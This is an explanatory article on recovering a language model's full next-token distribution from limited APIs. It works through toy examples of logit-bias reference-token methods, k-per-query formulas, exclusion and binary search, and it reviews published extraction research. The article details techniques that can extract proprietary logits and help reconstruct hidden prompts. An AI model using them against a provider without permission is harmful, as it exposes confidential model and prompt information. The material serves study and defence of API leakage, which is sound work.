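# Recovering a Language Model's Full Next-Token Distribution from a Limited API

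## What the model computes and what the API shows

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given an input text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Meta's Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000, so the distribution is a long list.

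Companies usually sell access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which takes a prompt from a customer's program and returns text. Few APIs return the whole distribution. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives size as the likely reason, and adds that providers may also want to prevent abuse. At four bytes per value, a distribution over 100,000 tokens takes up 400 kilobytes, and the model produces a new one for each token of text. So an API typically shows the chosen token and perhaps a few of the most likely alternatives. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a user can rebuild the rest through repeated queries. A year later, the paper by Finlayson and colleagues and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) presented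 cheaper methods, developed at the same time.

### From prompt to probabilities

Nearly all of the network's work goes into turning the prompt into a list of d numbers, the final hidden vector h. The hidden size d is much smaller than the vocabulary size v; in the first LLaMA models it ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. A single last layer then turns h into one score per token. This layer is the softmax matrix W, which has v rows and d columns, so that each token has its own row. Multiplying a token's row by h, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the token's logit, its unnormalised score. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

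$$z = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{v} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2 (all numbers here are invented). The network turns the prompt "Once upon a" into the hidden vector h = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit z | e^z | Probability p | Natural log of p |
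|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | (2, 1) | 5 | 148.41 | 0.8303 | −0.186 |
| midnight | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.1124 | −2.186 |
| hill | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.0413 | −3.186 |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.0152 | −4.186 |
| of | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.0008 | −7.186 |

For "time" the logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and its exponential is 148.41. The five exponentials add up to 178.74, so the probability of "time" is 148.41 / 178.74 = 0.8303. The last column lists the log-probabilities, or logprobs, the form in which APIs usually report probabilities. Each one equals the token's logit minus 5.186, the logarithm of 178.74. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation.

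### Why only differences between logits matter

Suppose the logits in the example were 15, 13, 12, 11 and 8, each of them 10 higher than before. The probabilities would not change at all. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and this factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{z_i}}{e^{c} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

Infinitely many sets of logits therefore produce the same distribution. No one can tell from the probabilities alone which set the model computed, so a recovery procedure can at best find the differences between logits, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

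The differences are enough. Choose a reference token r, usually the most likely one, and measure every other logit against it. Subtracting one logprob from another removes the shared term, so that $\log p_i - \log p_r = z_i - z_r$. With "time" as the reference token, the differences in the example are 0, −2, −3, −4 and −7. Setting the unknown logit of the reference token to zero and applying softmax gives back the distribution:

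$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i - z_r}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - z_r}}$$

The exponentials of the five differences are 1, 0.1353, 0.0498, 0.0183 and 0.0009. They add up to 1.2043, and 1 divided by 1.2043 is again 0.8303.

Finlayson and colleagues use the centred log-ratio transform, which has no reference token and instead subtracts the average of all v logprobs from each one. In the example it gives 3.2, 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 and −3.8, which are the original logits minus their mean, 1.8. The transform needs all the logprobs at once, whereas someone working through an API collects a few at a time. With a reference token, each difference needs only the logprobs of that token and the reference.

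### What the user can set and what comes back

Three features of an API matter for recovery. One is the list of top-k logprobs, the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* gives a maximum k of 20. With k = 2, the toy model's list would contain "time" at −0.186 and "midnight" at −2.186. A user can work out that the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.057, but not how it is divided among them.

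The logit bias b is a number that the user asks the API to add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. At the extremes, the bias in effect bans a token or forces the model to produce it. Banning a word can take more than one entry. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, "time" with and without a leading space are separate tokens, so a user who wants neither must bias both. Recovery depends on the bias applying to a single token, because it then changes the difference between that token's logit and every other token's logit by exactly b. All the probabilities change because the softmax denominator changes, but the differences among the other tokens' logits stay the same.

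Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The API divides all the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so the differences between them shrink as the temperature rises. In the example, "time" has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.57 at temperature 2. Dividing by zero is impossible, so by convention a temperature of zero means that the API always returns the most likely token. This argmax output contains only the token, without its probability or any other number.

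### Kinds of access, from most to least informative

APIs combine these features differently. The table shows how five kinds of API respond in the running example, with k = 2. The middle column is for a plain query, and the last column is for a query that adds 8 to the logit of "of". The temperature is 0 except in the last row, where it is 1.

| Access | Plain query | Query with a bias of 8 on "of" |
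|---|---|---|
| All logprobs | all five values | unnecessary |
| Top-k logprobs computed after the bias | time −0.186, midnight −2.186 | of −0.367, time −1.367 |
| Top-k logprobs that ignore the bias | time −0.186, midnight −2.186 | the same two values; the text reads "of" |
| Argmax output with a bias | time | of |
| Samples alone | "time" in about 83 of 100 responses | impossible |

An API that returns all logprobs already gives the full distribution. Carlini and colleagues start with an API that returns logits, which reveal even more, but they use it only to explain their method and knew of no production model that had one. Morris and colleagues also consider an API that returns the probability of any token the user names, so v requests, one for each token in the vocabulary, give the full distribution.

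If the API adds the bias before computing its top-k logprobs, the user can make any token appear in the response. A bias of 8 moves "of" from last place to first, so the response now includes its logprob, which depends on its logit. The original logit for "of" is 7 below the logit for "time", so the bias should put "of" ahead by 1. The returned logprobs, −0.367 for "of" and −1.367 for "time", do differ by 1.

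Other APIs compute the logprobs before applying the bias, so the bias affects only the choice of token. vLLM, a program that many operators use to serve open models, can do either. According to its guide, it returns "raw" logprobs by default, computed before any adjustment of the logits, but can instead return "processed" logprobs, computed afterwards. Its code documentation lists the logit bias among these adjustments, so raw logprobs leave it out. A user who sees only raw top-k logprobs therefore gets the same k values whatever the bias. The bias still affects the generated text, so this user can do everything that argmax output permits and also has k exact values. An exception to the ranking is an API that reports the raw logprob of whichever token it generated, even one outside the top k. The user can then force a token with a large bias and read its logprob directly.

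When the API returns only the most likely token but accepts a logit bias, each response shows only whether the bias was large enough to change that token. In the toy model, the output switches from "time" to "of" once the bias on "of" exceeds 7, so the two logits differ by 7. Finding this threshold takes several queries per token.

Samples alone give the least information about the distribution. At temperature 1, a user can count how often each token appears, and Morris and colleagues argue that enough such queries will reconstruct the distribution. But Finlayson and colleagues write that they know of no method for recovering full outputs without a logit bias. Both positions are defensible, because the number of samples needed depends on how rare the tokens are. In the toy model, "of" appears about once in 1,300 samples, and estimating its probability to within 10% takes roughly 130,000 samples.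 Many tokens in a real vocabulary are far rarer than that. Some APIs also cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, and then no number of samples will reveal them.

### Why anyone wants the unlikely tokens

The oldest use of full distributions in this literature is reconstructing hidden prompts. Many services put their own instructions before the user's text, and these instructions influence the whole distribution. Morris and colleagues trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct prompts from distributions, and it recovered 27% of the test prompts to Llama 2 word for word. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the distributions at several successive positions and recovered 60% of the prompts in one set of programming tasks, where the best earlier method had recovered 17%. Full outputs are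 also useful for training a copy of a model. A copy trained on the probabilities (soft labels), rather than only on the chosen token, can learn that "time" follows "Once upon a" and also that "midnight" is seven times as likely as "Tuesday". A third use is computing the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which measures how uncertain the model is and depends on every token's probability. In the toy model, the three least likely tokens hold 6% of the probability but contribute a third of the entropy. Finally, a customer may want to check which model an API is serving. Finlayson and colleagues could match a full output from a small model to the exact training checkpoint that produced it, and distinguish that checkpoint from the ones just before and after.

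Some of these aims can be met without the full distribution. *PTP* (2026) describes a prompt inverter that learns from generated text alone. For checking models, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares the logprobs of the first 20 tokens of the same answers across different computing environments, while *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only text and looks for responses that are unusually surprising under the model the provider claims to serve. In tests where a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A user who can obtain the full distribution through the API can determine whether a model has been substituted from far fewer responses.

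In 2023, Morris and colleagues ran a small experiment to investigate why unlikely tokens might reveal something about a prompt. They had GPT-4 replace one word near the beginning of each of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a close synonym. They then ran both versions through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared its next-token distributions at increasing distances from the swapped word. One measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, where p is the distribution for the original text and q the one for the altered text. The other was the Hamming distance, which they computed by writing each probability as a 16-bit number and counting the bits that differed.

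Further along in the paragraph, the KL divergence fell towards zero, but the Hamming distance did not. KL divergence weights each token's change by its probability, whereas the Hamming distance counts every flipped bit equally. If the swap had doubled the probability of "of" in the toy example, that token's term in the KL divergence would have a size of only about 0.0005. Morris and colleagues concluded that information about earlier words persists in the low-probability tokens after it has almost vanished from the likely ones.

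A scrambling function would also flip bits after a one-word change, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could recover the word from them. The inverters provide better evidence that the trace is readable. When Morris and colleagues trained one on only the 1,000 most likely tokens, which held 98% of the probability on average, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the true prompt on a scale up to 100, fell from 38.5 to 21.4. But when they blanked out parts of the distribution in another test, the inverter relied more on the likely tokens, and the least likely ones helped only slightly more than a random selection of the same size.

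Later work by Nazir and colleagues suggests how these results fit together. They gave their inverter the values of only d + 100 randomly chosen tokens, most of which would be unlikely on any given prompt. From a single position, it recovered 27.0% of the Llama 2 prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for the earlier inverter, which used all 32,000 values. This is possible because the logits vary in only d dimensions, so the unlikely tokens largely repeat the same information.

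## Recovery from top-k log-probabilities with a logit bias

If an API adds the logit bias before it computes its top-k logprobs, a user can choose which tokens appear in the list. The user raises the logits of a few unlikely tokens until they enter the top k, reads their logprobs, and then corrects for the bias. The correction must account for the softmax denominator, because raising one token's logit enlarges it and so lowers the probability of every other token. Several methods eliminate the unknown denominator, but they differ widely in how many digits of the result are correct.

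### Measuring tokens against the most likely one

The most dependable method uses a reference token. The user first sends the prompt without any bias and notes the most likely token, r. The user then repeats the prompt, each time adding a bias b to the logits of k − 1 other tokens but not to r. If b is large enough, the response lists those k − 1 tokens and r.

Let y stand for a returned logprob and D for the softmax denominator of the biased query, which the user cannot see. For a raised token i and the reference token r, the API computes

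$$y_i = z_i + b - \log D, \qquad y_r = z_r - \log D$$

The same unknown, log D, appears in both. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$z_i - z_r = y_i - y_r - b$$

The formula is exact, and it holds whichever other tokens the user raises in the same query.

Suppose we subtract 1 from each logit of the previous section's toy model, so that 5, 3, 2, 1 and −2 become 4, 2, 1, 0 and −3. The differences between the logits stay the same, so the API's responses do too. The table lists the responses to three queries with k = 3 and b = 10. A dash means the token is missing from the response.

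| Token | Logit | No bias | "midnight" and "hill" raised | "Tuesday" and "of" raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 4 | −0.186 | −8.314 | −6.051 |
| midnight | 2 | −2.186 | −0.314 | – |
| hill | 1 | −3.186 | −1.314 | – |
| Tuesday | 0 | – | – | −0.051 |
| of | −3 | – | – | −3.051 |

The first query identifies "time" as the reference token. The second query gives −0.314 + 8.314 − 10 = −2 for "midnight" and −3 for "hill". The third gives −0.051 + 6.051 − 10 = −4 for "Tuesday" and −3.051 + 6.051 − 10 = −7 for "of". All four values equal the true differences from the reference token. A user could skip the second query, because the unbiased list already contains "midnight" and "hill".

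The unbiased query also reveals the reference token's own logprob, here −0.186. Adding the difference to it gives the logprob of any other token, so "of" has a logprob of −7.186 and a probability of 0.00076. Finlayson and colleagues write the method in this form:

$$\log p_i = \log p_r + y_i - y_r - b$$

A user can therefore get the exact probabilities of a few tokens without collecting the rest of the vocabulary. Each query yields k − 1 logits, so recovering the full output takes 1/(k − 1) queries per logit, which is 0.25 when k is 5 and about 0.05 when k is 20.

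The most likely token is the best reference because it always stays in the top-k list. The user raises only k − 1 other tokens, so at most k − 1 can overtake it. If the user chose "Tuesday" as the reference in the toy model, "time" would take its place in the response, and the user could not do the subtraction.

The bias must lift each chosen token above every unraised token except r. A bias that is too small is easy to detect, because the token is missing from the response, and the user can try again with a larger one. Finlayson and colleagues apply the maximum bias from the start, assuming that no two logits differ by more than that. For most of the models and prompts that Carlini and colleagues used, every token's logit was within the permitted bias of the highest logit.

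Carlini and colleagues print the formula for their method with the wrong sign in front of b. In the toy example, their version puts the logit of "time" 16 below that of "Tuesday", when it is actually 4 above. Morris and colleagues had already described a version for k = 2, which needs one query for the most likely token and one for each of the others. They also use the fall in the top token's logprob to work out the change in the denominator. They treat the denominator as growing by $e^b$, when it actually grows by $(e^b - 1)e^{z_i}$, but the mistake cancels in the last step, so their formula for $\log p_i$ is exact and matches the one above.

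In exact arithmetic, biased queries could reveal only the differences between logits, because softmax cancels any constant added to all of them. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use rounding to recover that constant. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so the result of adding a small bias can depend on the absolute size of the logit. Given a known range for the logits and certain assumptions about the arithmetic, Chen and Gong recover a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 queries that return only the chosen token. A single recovered logit is enough to convert a full set of differences into the model's original logits. The constant does not affect the probabilities, and a provider can suppress the leak by subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias.

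### Recovering k tokens per query

The reference token occupies one of the k places in every list, so a full output takes v/(k − 1) queries rather than the v/k it would take if every place went to a new token. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and k = 5, Finlayson and colleagues give these figures as 25,000 and 20,000. An API that returns only one logprob has no room for a reference token alongside a new one, which raises the question of whether recovery is possible when k = 1.

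Without a reference token, the user can remove the denominator by using the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, starts with a single token. Let $p'_i = e^{y_i}$ be its probability after the bias. The bias multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by $e^b$ and leaves the combined weight of all the others alone. The odds of the token, which are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, therefore grow by a factor of $e^b$. To undo the bias, the user divides by the same factor:

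$$\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} = e^{-b}\,\frac{p'_i}{1 - p'_i}$$

The same reasoning works for k tokens. Suppose that the user raises k tokens by b, that all of them appear in the response, and that their biased probabilities add up to Q. The other tokens are invisible, but together they must hold 1 − Q. Multiplying each visible probability by $e^{-b}$ restores the right proportions between all the tokens. The total is then $1 - Q + e^{-b}Q$ instead of 1, and dividing by this total gives the original probability:

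$$p_i = \frac{e^{-b}\,p'_i}{1 - Q + e^{-b}Q}$$

Carlini and colleagues reach the same result by solving k linear equations. They fix the free constant in the logits so that the exponentials of all v logits add up to 1, which makes each logit equal to its token's logprob. In that form the formula reads

$$z_i = y_i - b - \log\Bigl(1 - (1 - e^{-b})\sum_{j} e^{y_j}\Bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the k tokens in the response.

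In the toy model, raising "hill", "Tuesday" and "of" by 10 pushes "time" and "midnight" out of the list. The three biased probabilities are 0.72086, 0.26519 and 0.01320. They add up to 0.99925, which leaves 0.00075 for the two missing tokens. For "hill", the numerator is 0.0000454 × 0.72086 = 0.0000327 and the denominator is 0.000792, so the recovered probability is 0.0413, which is correct.

Suppose the API rounds its logprobs to three decimals. It would report −0.327, −1.327 and −4.327, each 0.0003 too high. The sum of the probabilities rises only slightly, from 0.99925 to 0.99956, but the share left for the other tokens falls from 0.00075 to 0.00044. The formula now gives "hill" a probability of 0.068, which is 64% too high. With the same rounding, the reference-token method still recovers all the differences in the table correctly, and in general its error cannot exceed 0.001.

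### Why a large bias ruins the calculation

The trouble comes from subtracting Q from 1 when Q is almost 1. The leading digits cancel, leaving mostly rounding error. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation, and Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. both warn of it in this calculation.

With the odds formula for a single raised token, a small error in the returned logprob produces an error $1/(1 - p'_i)$ times as large in the logarithm of the recovered odds. The table applies this to a token with an original probability of one in a million.

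| Bias b | Biased probability | Left for all other tokens | Error grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 1.02 |
| 15 | 0.766 | 0.234 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 490 |
| 30 | 0.9999999 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 million |
| 100 | 1, to 37 decimal places | 4 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3 × 10³⁷ |

With a bias of 10, an error of 0.001 in the logprob changes the recovered probability by about 0.1%, but with a bias of 100 the probability can't be recovered at all. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the biased probability rounds to 1 and the API returns a logprob of 0. Putting Q = 1 into the formula for $p_i$ then gives a probability of 1 for a token whose true probability is one in a million, and the logarithmic version fails because it takes the logarithm of zero.

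The reference-token method still works with the same bias. Suppose that r has an unbiased probability of 0.5. After a bias of 100 on the rare token, the API returns 0 for that token and −86.88 for r. The formula gives 0 + 86.88 − 100 = −13.12, and 0.5 × $e^{-13.12}$ is one in a million. Almost no precision is lost, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 87 are less than 0.00001 apart. Both methods depend on how much probability the unraised tokens keep. The k-per-query formula finds this tiny quantity by subtraction, whereas the logprob of r gives its size directly on a logarithmic scale, where tiny numbers are no harder to store than large ones.

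A small bias avoids the cancellation but may not bring the token into the list. With a bias of 10, the one-in-a-million token rises only to 2%, and five other tokens may well be more likely. The right bias is therefore slightly above the smallest one that makes the token appear, and it differs from token to token.

Carlini and colleagues describe how openlogprobs, a program by Justin Chiu, deals with this. It first queries every token in the vocabulary with a low bias. It then raises the bias and queries only the tokens that have not yet appeared, repeating until it has seen every token. Each token is therefore measured at the first bias large enough to bring it into the returned list. Suppose the biases are 5, 10, 15 and so on, the API returns one logprob, and the most likely token has a probability of 0.5. The one-in-a-million token does not appear at 5 or 10. It appears at 15, where the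 error grows by a factor of only about four, so the program uses three queries on that token instead of one.

Another remedy is to set b to minus a rough estimate of the token's logprob, if the user already has one. Hayase and co-workers did this in their work on adversarial prompts. For the one-in-a-million token, a good estimate gives a bias of 13.8 and a biased probability of about one half, so errors only double.

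Once different tokens have different biases, the simple formula with a single b no longer applies. Carlini and colleagues give a general version that accepts any set of biases and any set of returned tokens. They treat the exponentials of the logits as the unknowns. If a query adds the bias $b_j$ to each token j, and the response contains token i with logprob $y_i$, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{v} e^{b_j}\, e^{z_j} = e^{b_i - y_i}\, e^{z_i}$$

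Each returned logprob thus gives one linear equation. Because adding a constant to all the logits changes no response, the user must fix one logit and then needs at least v − 1 equations to find the rest. With more responses, a least-squares fit can average out some of the error. The fit can also use responses that contain the wrong tokens.

### When the API returns a single logprob

Carlini and colleagues also considered an API stricter than they thought any provider would adopt in practice, to see whether restricting the two features could prevent recovery. It returns only the logprob of the most likely token, and the user can give each token either no bias or a bias of −1, so an unlikely token can never appear in a response.

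Lowering an unlikely token by 1 nevertheless shrinks its contribution to the softmax denominator, and the top token's probability rises slightly. Let t be the lowered token, and let $y_{\text{top}}$ and $y'_{\text{top}}$ be the top token's logprobs before and after. The weight of t falls to 1/e of its former value, so the denominator shrinks by a factor of $1 - (1 - 1/e)\,p_t$. Hence

$$y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}} = \log\bigl(1 - (1 - 1/e)\,p_t\bigr), \qquad p_t = \frac{1 - e^{\,y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}}}{1 - 1/e}$$

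In the toy model, lowering the logit of "midnight" by 1 raises the logprob of "time" from −0.1859 to −0.1123. The old logprob minus the new one is −0.0737 (from the unrounded values), and its exponential is 0.9290. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.0710, and dividing by 0.6321 (1 − e⁻¹) gives 0.112, the probability of "midnight". The result is a probability, as derived in the paper's appendix and confirmed by this example, although the main text calls it a logprob. To get the logprob, a user must take the logarithm.

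All tokens share the same unbiased query, so the method needs one query per logit. It works poorly for unlikely tokens because the change it measures shrinks in proportion to the token's probability. Lowering "of", with a probability of 0.00076, moves the logprob of "time" by 0.0005. If the API rounded to three decimals, the values would be −0.186 and −0.185, and the formula would give "of" twice its actual probability. A token with a probability of one in a billion moves the logprob by 0.0000000006, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near −0.19 are about 0.000000015 apart, so the two responses are identical and the formula gives a probability of zero. The method also compares two separate responses, so if the API's answers to the same query vary, that variation can hide the change.

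Most of this weakness comes from the size of the bias. For a general bias b on token t, the top token's logprob falls by

$$\log\bigl(1 + (e^{b} - 1)\,p_t\bigr)$$

as long as t does not overtake it. With b = −1, a one-in-a-million token moves the logprob by 0.0000006. With b = 10, it moves it by 0.022, about 34,000 times as much. So if an API returns one logprob but allows ordinary positive biases, a user can recover rare tokens far more accurately than the −1 method suggests. The user can either raise the token to just below the top and measure the fall, or raise it above the top and apply the odds formula.

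### Excluding the tokens already known

A user who wants only the most likely tokens, but does not know which they are, can find them by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The first query uses no bias and returns the k most likely tokens. The second lowers the logits of those k tokens by a large amount, so the next k take their places. The third does the same for all 2k, and so on. Raising tokens instead would take more queries, because the user would have to go through the whole vocabulary to be sure of missing none.

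The correction is simpler than before, because the user already knows the probabilities of the lowered tokens. Call their sum P. Lowering them by b shrinks their combined weight from P to $e^{-b}P$, so the whole denominator shrinks by a factor of $1 - P + e^{-b}P$. The probability of every remaining token grows accordingly, and multiplying by the same factor undoes it, as Finlayson shows:

$$p_i = p'_i\,(1 - P + e^{-b}P)$$

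In the toy model with k = 3, the unbiased query returns "time", "midnight" and "hill", which have a total probability of 0.9840. The other tokens therefore share the remaining 0.0160. Lowering the logits of the top three by 100 makes their probabilities negligible, and the next query returns "Tuesday" with probability 0.953 and "of" with probability 0.047. Multiplying these by 0.0160 gives the correct original probabilities, 0.0152 and 0.0008.

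The procedure stops when the user runs out of biases. When Carlini and colleagues did their work, OpenAI's API accepted biases for at most 300 tokens per query. A script by the programmer ed1d1a8d, last updated in March 2024, automates the exclusion with a bias of −100. According to its comments, it can return at most 305 logprobs, and requests for 290 or more sometimes fail. The limit of 305 is consistent with 300 excluded tokens plus a final list of five, which would take 61 queries. Raising tokens avoids this limit because each query biases only k − 1 or k tokens.

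Repeated exclusion therefore yields a short list of likely tokens instead of the full distribution. This is enough for many purposes, since a few hundred tokens often hold nearly all the probability. But losing the rest would seriously hurt the reconstruction of hidden prompts. Morris and colleagues' inverter did much worse with the 1,000 most likely tokens than with the whole vocabulary.

The formula also subtracts P from 1, and P approaches 1 as the list of known tokens grows. Errors in the early logprobs then carry over into all the later ones. The script computes 1 − P with a function that stays accurate when the result is small. This keeps the user's computer from adding to the error, but it cannot restore digits that the API has already rounded away.

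### Reading several generated positions per query

All the methods so far use only the position directly after the prompt. But a model can generate many tokens in one response, and the API returns a top-k list with each. Carlini and colleagues use this to obtain values for several texts at once.

OpenAI's API once made this easy. A user could ask it to repeat the prompt and return logprobs for every token in it, so the user got a list for each position from one long prompt. OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023. Users could then see logprobs only for generated tokens, so they had to control what the model generated.

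The user picks a token x and forces the model to produce it again and again. To do this, the user gives x a very large bias $b_x$ and gives k − 1 other tokens a smaller bias b. The smaller bias must be large enough to put those tokens into the list at every position, but small enough that x always wins. If the prompt is "Once upon a" and x is "hill", the response reads "hill hill hill" and so on. Its first list belongs to "Once upon a", its second to "Once upon a hill" and its third to "Once upon a hill hill". At each position x serves as the reference token, and the formula now has to account for two biases:

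$$z_i - z_x = y_i - y_x - b + b_x$$

For the first position in the toy model, suppose k = 3, "hill" has a bias of 20, and "Tuesday" and "of" each have a bias of 10. Their biased logits are 21, 10 and 7. The highest logit among the other tokens is 4, so these three are the top 3, and the API returns their logprobs as about 0, −11 and −14. Relative to "hill", the unbiased logit of "Tuesday" is therefore −11 − 0 − 10 + 20 = −1, and that of "of" is −14 − 0 − 10 + 20 = −4. These match the differences between the true logits, which are 1, 0 and −3.

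A response with m generated tokens yields m(k − 1) logits, or 1/(m(k − 1)) queries per logit. For m = 20 and k = 5, one query recovers 80 logits. Longer responses also use fewer tokens per logit. Carlini and colleagues counted seven tokens of overhead in every query to gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model. With a one-token prompt and a one-token response, a query uses nine tokens to recover four logits, or 2.25 tokens per logit. With the same prompt and a 20-token response, it uses 28 tokens to recover 80 logits, or 0.35 tokens per logit.

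The saving helps only a user who needs the distributions for many texts and does not care which texts they are. To complete the distribution after "Once upon a", the user must still work through the vocabulary k − 1 tokens at a time. The additional positions provide full outputs for "Once upon a hill" and the longer texts that follow it. Few people would want these outputs for their own sake, but they are useful for collecting an output basis, which requires about d full outputs from almost any prompts. If the model produces a token other than x, the later lists belong to a different text, but the user can see this in the response and discard them.

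### Measured precision

Carlini and colleagues tested three of these methods by comparing the recovered logits with the true ones. They measured precision as the average number of bits on which the two agree. Agreement to $n$ bits means an error of roughly one part in $2^n$.

| Method | Logprobs returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
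| k tokens per query | 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top token only, bias of −1 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, so the reference-token method recovered the logits almost perfectly. A precision of 11.5 bits corresponds to an error of about one part in 2,900, and 6.1 bits to about one part in 70. If a token's logit is 7 below the reference, an error of one part in 70 shifts the logit by 0.1 and the token's probability by about 10%.

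In theory, the method with k tokens per query is the fastest, needing 0.2 queries per logit with five logprobs per response, against 0.25 for the reference-token method. In the test, it needed 0.64 and lost half of the bits of precision. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability. The linear equations behind the formula can be ill-conditioned, so tiny errors in the logprobs lead to large errors in the solution, and the user must then adjust the bias and send the query again. These repeats use up the queries the method was meant to save, and cancellation still leaves errors in the values the user finally accepts.

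Even without this problem, leaving out the reference token would save at most a fifth of the queries for k = 5 and a twentieth for k = 20. The k-per-query formula is worth using mainly when k is 1, which leaves no room for a reference token, or 2, where the reference token takes up half of the list.

The top-1 method's average of 6.1 bits applies to an API that allows no bias except −1, so it is a poor guide to an API that returns one logprob but accepts larger biases. Carlini and colleagues do not name the model they tested. They also do not report the errors for likely and unlikely tokens separately, and the derivation suggests that the unlikely ones were recovered with far fewer than 6.1 bits of precision. The 23.0 bits require an API that returns its logprobs at close to full 32-bit precision. If an API rounds to three decimals, the reference-token method will have errors of up to 0.001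 in each difference, whatever the bias.

Experiments on commercial models also give indirect evidence that the recovered logits are accurate. Carlini and colleagues used the multi-position form of the reference-token method on five OpenAI models because it was the most precise and needed the fewest queries. They calculated each model's hidden size from the recovered logits, and OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Badly distorted logits would be unlikely to have produced five correct sizes, although this result does not measure the error in any single logit.

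## Recovery when only the chosen token is visible

If an API returns no logprobs, or only logprobs that ignore the bias, a user can still recover the logits by setting the temperature to zero and finding, for each token, the bias at which the output switches to it. Each response shows only which token was chosen, so this takes more queries per logit than the reference-token method.

### Finding one token's threshold

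Let $g_i = z_r - z_i$ be the gap between the logit of the reference token r and that of token i. If the user adds a bias b to token i alone, the API returns i when b is larger than $g_i$ and r when b is smaller. It never returns a third token, because the logits of all the others stay below that of r. The smallest bias that makes the API return i is therefore equal to $g_i$.

Binary search finds this threshold. Suppose the gap lies between 0 and B, the largest bias that the API accepts.

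1. Set a lower limit L = 0 and an upper limit U = B.
2. Send the prompt with a bias of (L + U)/2 on token i.
3. If the API returns i, lower U to that bias. If it returns r, raise L to that bias.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until U − L is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. The midpoint is the estimate of the gap.

The table shows the search for "of" in the toy model, where the true gap to "time" is 7. The largest bias is 100 and the tolerance is 0.1.

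| Query | Bias on "of" | Output | The gap lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | of | 0 and 50 |
| 2 | 25 | of | 0 and 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | of | 0 and 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | time | 6.25 and 12.5 |
| 5 | 9.375 | of | 6.25 and 9.375 |
| 6 | 7.813 | of | 6.25 and 7.813 |
| 7 | 7.031 | of | 6.25 and 7.031 |
| 8 | 6.641 | time | 6.641 and 7.031 |
| 9 | 6.836 | time | 6.836 and 7.031 |
| 10 | 6.934 | time | 6.934 and 7.031 |

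The midpoint of the last interval is 6.98. Every query halves the interval, so after n queries its width is $B/2^n$. The search can stop once this is no larger than ε, which takes

$$n = \log_2 (B/\varepsilon)$$

queries, rounded up. Here $\log_2(100/0.1)$ is 9.97, so the search needs ten. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only 3.3 queries per token.

An error of 0.1 in the gap changes the ratio $p_i/p_r$ by about 10%, whether the token is common or extremely rare. After measuring every gap, the user applies softmax to the differences to get the whole distribution. If the API also reports the unbiased logprob of the top token, the user can subtract a token's gap from it to get that token's logprob without measuring the other gaps. Nazir and colleagues describe this combination for OpenAI's API, although their formula adds the bias instead of subtracting it.

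Morris and colleagues instead start with a small bias, double it until the token wins, and then search below that value, so they don't need to know B in advance. For "of", biases of 1, 2 and 4 fail and 8 succeeds, so the gap lies between 4 and 8. Their pseudocode then resets the lower limit to 0, which wastes one query per token.

If a token's gap is larger than B, no permitted bias on that token alone can make it win. Carlini and colleagues point out that a user can extend the range towards 2B by also lowering the logits of the leading tokens. They did not pursue this because nearly all the gaps they found were smaller than B.

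In 2023, Morris and colleagues tested binary search on a simulated API that ran Llama 2, allowed one biased token per query and returned only the argmax token. They gave their prompt inverter the recovered distributions and, for comparison, distributions estimated by repeated sampling. Binary search produced useful distributions with fewer queries than sampling did. They attribute this to the information in very unlikely tokens, which random sampling almost never produces. The test measured the quality of the reconstructed prompts, so it doesn't show how accurate the recovered logits were.

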